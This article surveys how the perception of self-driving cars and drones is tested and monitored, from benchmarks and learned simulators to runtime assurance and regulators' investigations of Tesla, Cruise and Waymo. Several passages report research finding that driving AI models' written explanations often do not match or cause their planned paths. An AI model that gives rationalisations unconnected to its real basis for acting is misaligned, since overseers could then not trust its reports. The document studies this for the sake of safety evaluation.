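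In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues used their DriveBench benchmark to test 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clear, degraded and completely black images. On multiple-choice questions about what nearby objects were doing, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 59.0% right with the images and 59.5% with black ones. People got 93.3% right with clear images. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which often gave the models enough information to make a plausible guess.

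Not every model behaved this way. The score of the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% without images, so it had evidently been using them. These models are now old, and most answered questions instead of driving. The black-image control is still worth running on any new model, because it takes very little effort and detects explanations that don't depend on the scene.

A model can also describe the scene correctly and drive on some other basis. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They rewrote the models' explanations before the models planned a path, for example changing a plan to move left around a stopped truck into a plan to move right. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared what remained with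 the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved the path at most 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler generally affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in each explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned it, which is good evidence that the text depends on the image. But the new paths did not always match the new explanations.

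The simplest test compared the direction each model stated with the direction it planned. AutoVLA's planned path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may understate Alpamayo-1.5's consistency a little, because its explanations often describe small movements within a lane. If the road bends right, a car can move half a metre to the left in its lane and still finish to the right of where it started. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be a better test.

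Other experiments also show that a driving model's explanation can fail to match its planned path. Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, and the share of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a small sideways error in the written record of the car's past positions sent the planned path far off course, while the explanation stayed correct. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes the risk that explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

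*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. The researchers trained a model by rewarding it for keeping the scene, the explanation and the path consistent, then tested it on 66 scenes with hazards such as fires and falling cyclists edited in. Its explanation and path were both suitable in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three, so the difference could easily be chance. The low rates for both models are the more reliable result.

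Foutter and colleagues also point out that consistency can't prove that the explanation caused the action. A model could compute its path and write a matching explanation separately. Only an intervention can show whether the explanation caused the path. If it did, the path should turn right when a tester overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right".

### Testing inside a learned world

Most of these tests feed a model fixed images and read its plan, so the plan doesn't affect the images that follow. To change that, developers increasingly use learned world models, which are neural networks that generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned movement. *ZYT-World* (2026) notes that the alternative, road testing, is expensive and rarely produces dangerous events.

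However, the simulator is now a learned system too, and its errors are as hard to find as the car's. Human drivers almost always brake for pedestrians, so a world model trained on their driving has hardly any examples of a car that doesn't. When the car under test fails to brake, the generated pedestrian might step back, fade away or turn into a lamp post. The simulator is therefore likely to be least reliable when the car fails to yield, which is the failure these tests most need to detect.

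Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for such simulators. The first requires only that the images look right. The second also requires the simulator to respond differently to different actions. The third requires it to stay within declared conditions in which developers have checked its responses, and the fourth requires that developers can tell whether the simulator or the car caused a failure. Only at the fifth level, where results in the simulator have been shown to predict results on real roads, would a pass count as safety evidence. They applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, and the one with the better-looking images was worse at following the car's actions. Two simulators are too few to establish a pattern, but the result shows that realistic video does not guarantee accurate responses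 to the car's actions.

The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that one learned world model can now be used both to train an agent and to test it, and developers sometimes do this. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes an end-to-end driving model that trained in generated scenes and then had fewer collisions in 1,000 further test scenes. The test scenes came from separate recordings, which reduces the risk that the model had memorised them, but a fault in the generator could still affect both training and testing. For example, if generated pedestrians always step back, the car can learn to rely on that and still pass the test.

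Checks against something outside the simulator are more convincing. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks that its simulator was not causing the failures. *X-World 1.6* (2026) tries to reproduce known failures in simulation. It also reports that the company's own road testers noticed better driving after training, but gives no numbers. Testers can recreate real flights in a simulator, and the same method would work for yielding, for example with a dummy crossing a track.

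### Cars already on the road

Tesla is the best-known maker of an end-to-end system in public use. It said in 2024 that version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software had replaced the hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network. A human driver still has to supervise the system in privately owned Teslas. Chinese carmakers, including Xiaomi, Li Auto and XPeng, have also sold driver assistance that they describe as end-to-end.

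The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has examined Tesla's software mainly after problems occurred. Under current US law, a fully self-driving car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no special approval from the agency, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026). In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has neither, but the investigation does not concern what the car perceives.

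Other investigations concern perception more directly. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) recounts that NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A second investigation, which Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) dates to 9 October 2025, covers about 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. It followed 58 reports of cars running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In October 2026, the agency also began investigating whether Tesla's robotaxis ignore speed limits near schools. According to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*, the evidence at that point was one report to the agency, three from social media and three video links.

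Reports and videos can establish that a car ran a red light, but they usually can't show whether the software failed to detect the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it and drove on. A recall that improves detection in the dark would not help if the software had detected the light and driven on.

Paired tests could narrow this down without access to the network. Investigators could close a street and drive the same robotaxi past the same school-zone sign, covering the sign in half of the runs. If the robotaxi's speed is the same either way, the sign has no effect on its driving there. If it slows only when the sign is uncovered, they can dim, tilt or partly hide the sign until the robotaxi no longer slows.

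A track allows perhaps a few dozen such runs a day. To run thousands, the agency would need Tesla to accept edited camera recordings and return the planned paths. This would reveal much less about the design than handing over the weights, so it is a modest request. The agency would also have to confirm that the software it is testing is the version in the cars.

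## Checking perception while the system is in service

A regulator has to confirm the software version because the maker may have updated the software since the last test, and an update can change what a car or drone detects. Hardware also changes in service. Lenses collect dirt, and a knock that turns a camera by one degree shifts the estimated position of an aircraft 1.9 kilometres away by 33 metres.

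A system's surroundings can also change after it enters service. Engineers designed TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, for the traffic of the 1990s, and Katz and colleagues note that it has issued many needless alerts as traffic around busy airports has increased. Surroundings can change within hours, too. The crane that two Amazon delivery drones hit in Tolleson in October 2025 had gone up about two hours before the first impact, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The people who approve a system can't anticipate every such change, so the system has to check itself as it runs, and somebody has to collect evidence of what it misses.

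### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes a design called runtime assurance. It lets a drone use software that its maker can't certify by ordinary means, such as a neural-network autopilot. ASTM calls this software the complex function. The design adds four trusted parts, each of which the maker must assure to the level that a safety assessment requires. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency. A safety monitor tracks the drone and the complex function. If the drone gets too close to a predefined limit, the monitor operates a switch that transfers control to a recovery function, such as a program that makes the drone climb or land.

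The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the limit. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second must not cross the edge of an airfield. If the monitor needs half a second to detect the problem, the recovery function needs half a second to take over, and the drone needs four seconds to turn away, the monitor's trigger point must be at least 125 metres from the edge. The design works only in situations where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls these situations the system's coverage.

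Fighter aircraft use the same idea to avoid hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system pulled it out of the dive. The system could compare the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map.

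No stored map shows where gliders are. If the complex function is a camera detector, the monitor can't rely on the detector's list of objects, because F3269 bars the trusted parts from using unassured data directly. The monitor would need a separate, reliable source for the glider's position, but a designer with such a source could use it for steering and would hardly need the camera. A practical perception monitor therefore has the easier job of recognising when the detector is likely to be missing aircraft, without having to find them itself.

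### What a monitor can compare with

A monitor can compare the outputs of two sensors. In the Canadian helicopter trials, the radar detected most aircraft below the horizon and the camera detected none, so such a monitor would probably have detected most of the camera's misses. But on its sensitive settings the radar also made about 57 false detections for each intercept analysed, and a monitor that reacted to all of them would have been useless. Disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the sensors won't disagree if both miss the same aircraft.

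A monitor can also check whether readings are physically possible. In December 2024, two Amazon drones on test flights in Pendleton, Oregon, cut power to their propellers in mid-air, four minutes apart, at 217 and 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), an update had made the lidar sensors more prone to errors in rain, and their faulty readings led the software to treat the drones as landed. The NTSB's probable cause statement for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and doesn't mention rain. Even in free fall, a drone takes 3.7 seconds to drop 217 feet, so a monitor could reject any reading that reached zero faster than that. It could also compare the lidar readings with air pressure, or with a second landing sensor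 like the one Claims Journal says the previous model carried.

Physics also limits how other road users can move. A pedestrian in the middle of an open road can't vanish, so a monitor can raise an alarm if her track disappears. But parked cars often hide pedestrians, and a car that assumed each of them was still there would slow down for many who had walked away. The check also can't reveal a pedestrian the software never detected.

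Some monitors detect unfamiliar input by comparing the current image, or the network's activations, with those from training, and warn if the difference is large. This works for thick fog or a muddy lens. But a harmless field of purple flowers may also trigger a warning, and a grey glider in front of an ordinary hillside would probably not trigger one because it changes only a few pixels.

Objects with known positions provide a more direct test. A car with a detailed map can check whether it detects a mapped road sign at the usual distance. A drone can check whether its camera independently detects aircraft that broadcast their positions. If a fleet had 100 such encounters a day for 30 days without a miss, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This result would apply only to aircraft that look like those that broadcast, so it would exclude many gliders.

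A system can also identify a missed detection afterwards. If a drone first detects an aircraft at 500 metres, closing at 75 metres per second, software can calculate that it was about 1,250 metres away ten seconds earlier and search for it in the images recorded then. This is too late to help on that flight, but it gives the operator a confirmed miss to count and study. The method cannot reveal aircraft that the system never detects.

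False alarms limit all of these methods, and they make up a larger share of alarms as the detector improves. Suppose a detector is unreliable for one minute in 100, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes, the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 99 false ones. With a better detector, unreliable for one minute in 1,000, the same monitor raises nine true alarms and about 100 false ones.

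### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla began moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced a monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the monitor had failed to detect common conditions that impair visibility or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency also revealed crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

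Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA can't calculate the monitor's catch rate from these crashes alone, because it would need data on every drive in which the view deteriorated, including those where the driver took over in time. To calculate the false-alarm rate, it would also need a count of needless warnings.

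In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and Electrek reports that the agency is examining six more incidents.

In July 2026, more than 20 months after opening its inquiry, NHTSA was still gathering evidence about Tesla software already in use on public roads. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how far away the system can detect objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare, how long it takes to recognise an obscured view, and which conditions it can't recognise. It also asks for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". By comparison, before anyone installs a safety laser scanner, its maker has to state the smallest object it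 can detect.

### When stopping is dangerous

A warehouse cart whose sensors are unreliable can stop within a metre or so and wait, losing a few seconds' work. A car that stops in a motorway lane may get hit from behind. Pulling over avoids that, but the car needs to perceive the space around it to do so safely.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian. A driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane then hit her too and pulled over with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

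| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track, then picks her up only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would have avoided contact |
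| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

Some simple checks worked. The taxi braked because the software detected that something occupied the road ahead, even though it no longer recognised a person. Later, a wheel spun against her body, and the resulting mismatch put the software into a degraded mode that stopped the taxi. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the software had tracked her for 36 seconds before it lost track of her, and nothing prevented the taxi from moving while she was unaccounted for. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

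The taxi also had no need to pull over. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not detect this because of a location error, according to Carrier Management (2024). A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the investigators found no fault in the sensors, so a component test would have passed them.

Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled units drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one every three and a half months to three years. Cruise updated the software so that the taxi would have stayed still in the same situation. NHTSA closed the federal inquiry in January 2025, noting that Cruise had ceased operations (*Automated Driving System*, 2025).

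Aircraft have fewer safe options. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, and one that can hover eventually runs out of battery. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes how Amazon's drone responds to some failures by switching to vertical flight and using its onboard perception to look for a clear landing spot. If perception has failed, this fallback may fail too. Testing it is also risky. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) covers a test of Amazon's contingency landing in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone overhead. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the drone.

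A large ship can't stop quickly either. International manoeuvring standards allow it up to 15 times its length to stop with the engines full astern, which is three kilometres for a 200-metre ship. Once stopped, it drifts, and in a busy channel other ships have to steer around it. Slowing down early and calling a human is usually safer, but it requires a monitor that gives many minutes' warning.

An operator can also use a fallback for the whole fleet, such as holding every flight on a route as soon as one drone fails to report. In Tolleson, the first drone hit the crane at about 9:49 (NTSB, 2025) and the second at about 9:58 (NTSB, 2025, separate record). A hold would cause little disruption and might have saved the second drone. The NTSB's factual reports on the two collisions don't give a probable cause.

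### Waymo and the school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains why Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped and then drove on. Waymo had long programmed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the taxis predicted other road users' behavior, and some then moved off because the software classified them as blocking the school bus.

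Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. No collisions had occurred, so this is a good example of learning from service. But outsiders were finding cases too. NHTSA opened its inquiry after a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses.

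Those cameras also showed that the problem continued after the update. By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin that school year, according to the district (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

In a later case with a different cause, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had detected its own uncertainty, as a monitor should, and the car was already in a safe position. Requiring the car to stay there until the bus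 moved or its signals were clearly off would have been safer than relying on one answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### What makers must record and report

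The automated-driving rules that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 depend heavily on evidence collected while vehicles are in service. The rules are a regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, and a parallel technical regulation, No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

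According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for oversight. The drafters made the visual-image entry in the data-recording table mandatory. An image can sometimes show an object that the software missed and therefore left out of its log of detected objects.

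A recorder also needs a trigger to save the data. The drafting papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises tie some reporting thresholds to the triggers of crash recorders. Trade bodies for car makers and suppliers argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles, and that a detected collision is more reliable. Their objection to deceleration is reasonable, since trucks brake hard for many reasons. But neither trigger would save the data when a truck fails to detect a cyclist and passes 30 centimetres away, because the truck neither brakes nor collides.

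Airlines have a better system for reporting close calls. When TCAS instructs an airliner to climb or descend, the aircraft's transponder can send that instruction to suitably equipped ground radars. US rules also require the operator to notify the NTSB immediately if an aircraft on an instrument flight plan had to follow the instruction to avert a substantial risk of collision. Road regulators could require a report whenever a car makes an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a person. Like the truck, however, TCAS misses close calls with things it doesn't detect. It issues no instruction for a glider without a transponder, so a near miss with one produces no automatic report.

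### Misses that leave no report

Reports triggered by the system's own reaction can show late detections but not complete misses. To find complete misses, operators need a separate record, such as video from the cameras on Austin's buses, data from a ground radar near a drone route, or a log from the other aircraft. Operators could install such equipment at a sample of sites and compare its record with the vehicles' logs, which at a few well-equipped crossings would reveal more about missed pedestrians than the absence of crash reports over millions of miles.

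Companies already hold much useful evidence. In its Cruise inquiry, NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts, only five of which involved a collision, so a regulator that had waited for collisions would have seen fewer than one in 200 of these conflicts. But company records can have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

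Access to the logs also depends on the company's candour. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because, according to the state, the company hadn't disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged the omission. The public has even less access, and Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* how little people can learn from redacted federal records. Senator Markey's office (2026) complains in a letter of dangerous gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

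Another Waymo case shows why access to sensor data matters. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo's account may well be true, but only someone with the sensor data can check when she became visible and when the car detected her.

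Makers can reasonably decline to publish everything, since video shows faces and logs can expose trade secrets. Neither concern justifies withholding data from an investigator bound to confidentiality. The public could then receive counts of confirmed misses, along with the number of miles or encounters and the software version.

### When an update needs new tests

Under the runtime assurance standard F3269, a maker can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the trusted parts still limit what it can do. This argument is reasonable when the monitor has a terrain map, but it is much weaker for perception, because the monitor might not raise an alarm if a new detector missed more gliders.

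Aviation has treated TCAS far more strictly. According to Katz and colleagues, even small changes to it need extensive analysis before approval, because they can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Changes to learned detectors are also hard to predict, since retraining one to find aircraft against ploughed fields could make it worse at finding them against clouds. Waymo's August release changed predictions about other road users and ended up affecting how its cars behaved around school buses, so testing only what developers meant to change isn't enough.

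Any change to a detector's weights, the sensors, or the tracking and prediction software should trigger a full rerun of recorded and simulated encounters, with separate results for each condition. The outside tester should add cases that the maker hasn't used. New physical tests are warranted if the hardware or its mounting changes, if the operational design domain grows, or if the results get worse in any condition. An update to the passenger display doesn't require any of these tests if it can't affect the driving.

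Strict retesting can delay urgent repairs. The FAA approved Amazon's changes to altitude sensing on 12 March 2025, nearly three months after the Pendleton crashes, according to DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 drones crashed* (2025). Until a repair for a known fault is proven, the operator can avoid the situations where the fault matters. Austin's school district told CBS News that it had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while students were boarding and leaving buses, but that the company refused. A regulator could have made this restriction a condition of continued service. The UN's drafters have left system updates and their thresholds for later work.

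Releasing an update to part of the fleet first lets the operator compare it directly with the old version. Suppose the old version misses 1 object in 1,000 and the new one misses 2 in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters each, they would miss about 10 and 20, and the old version would miss 20 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 independently checked encounters a day for each version, the operator could expect to notice the decline in about ten days.
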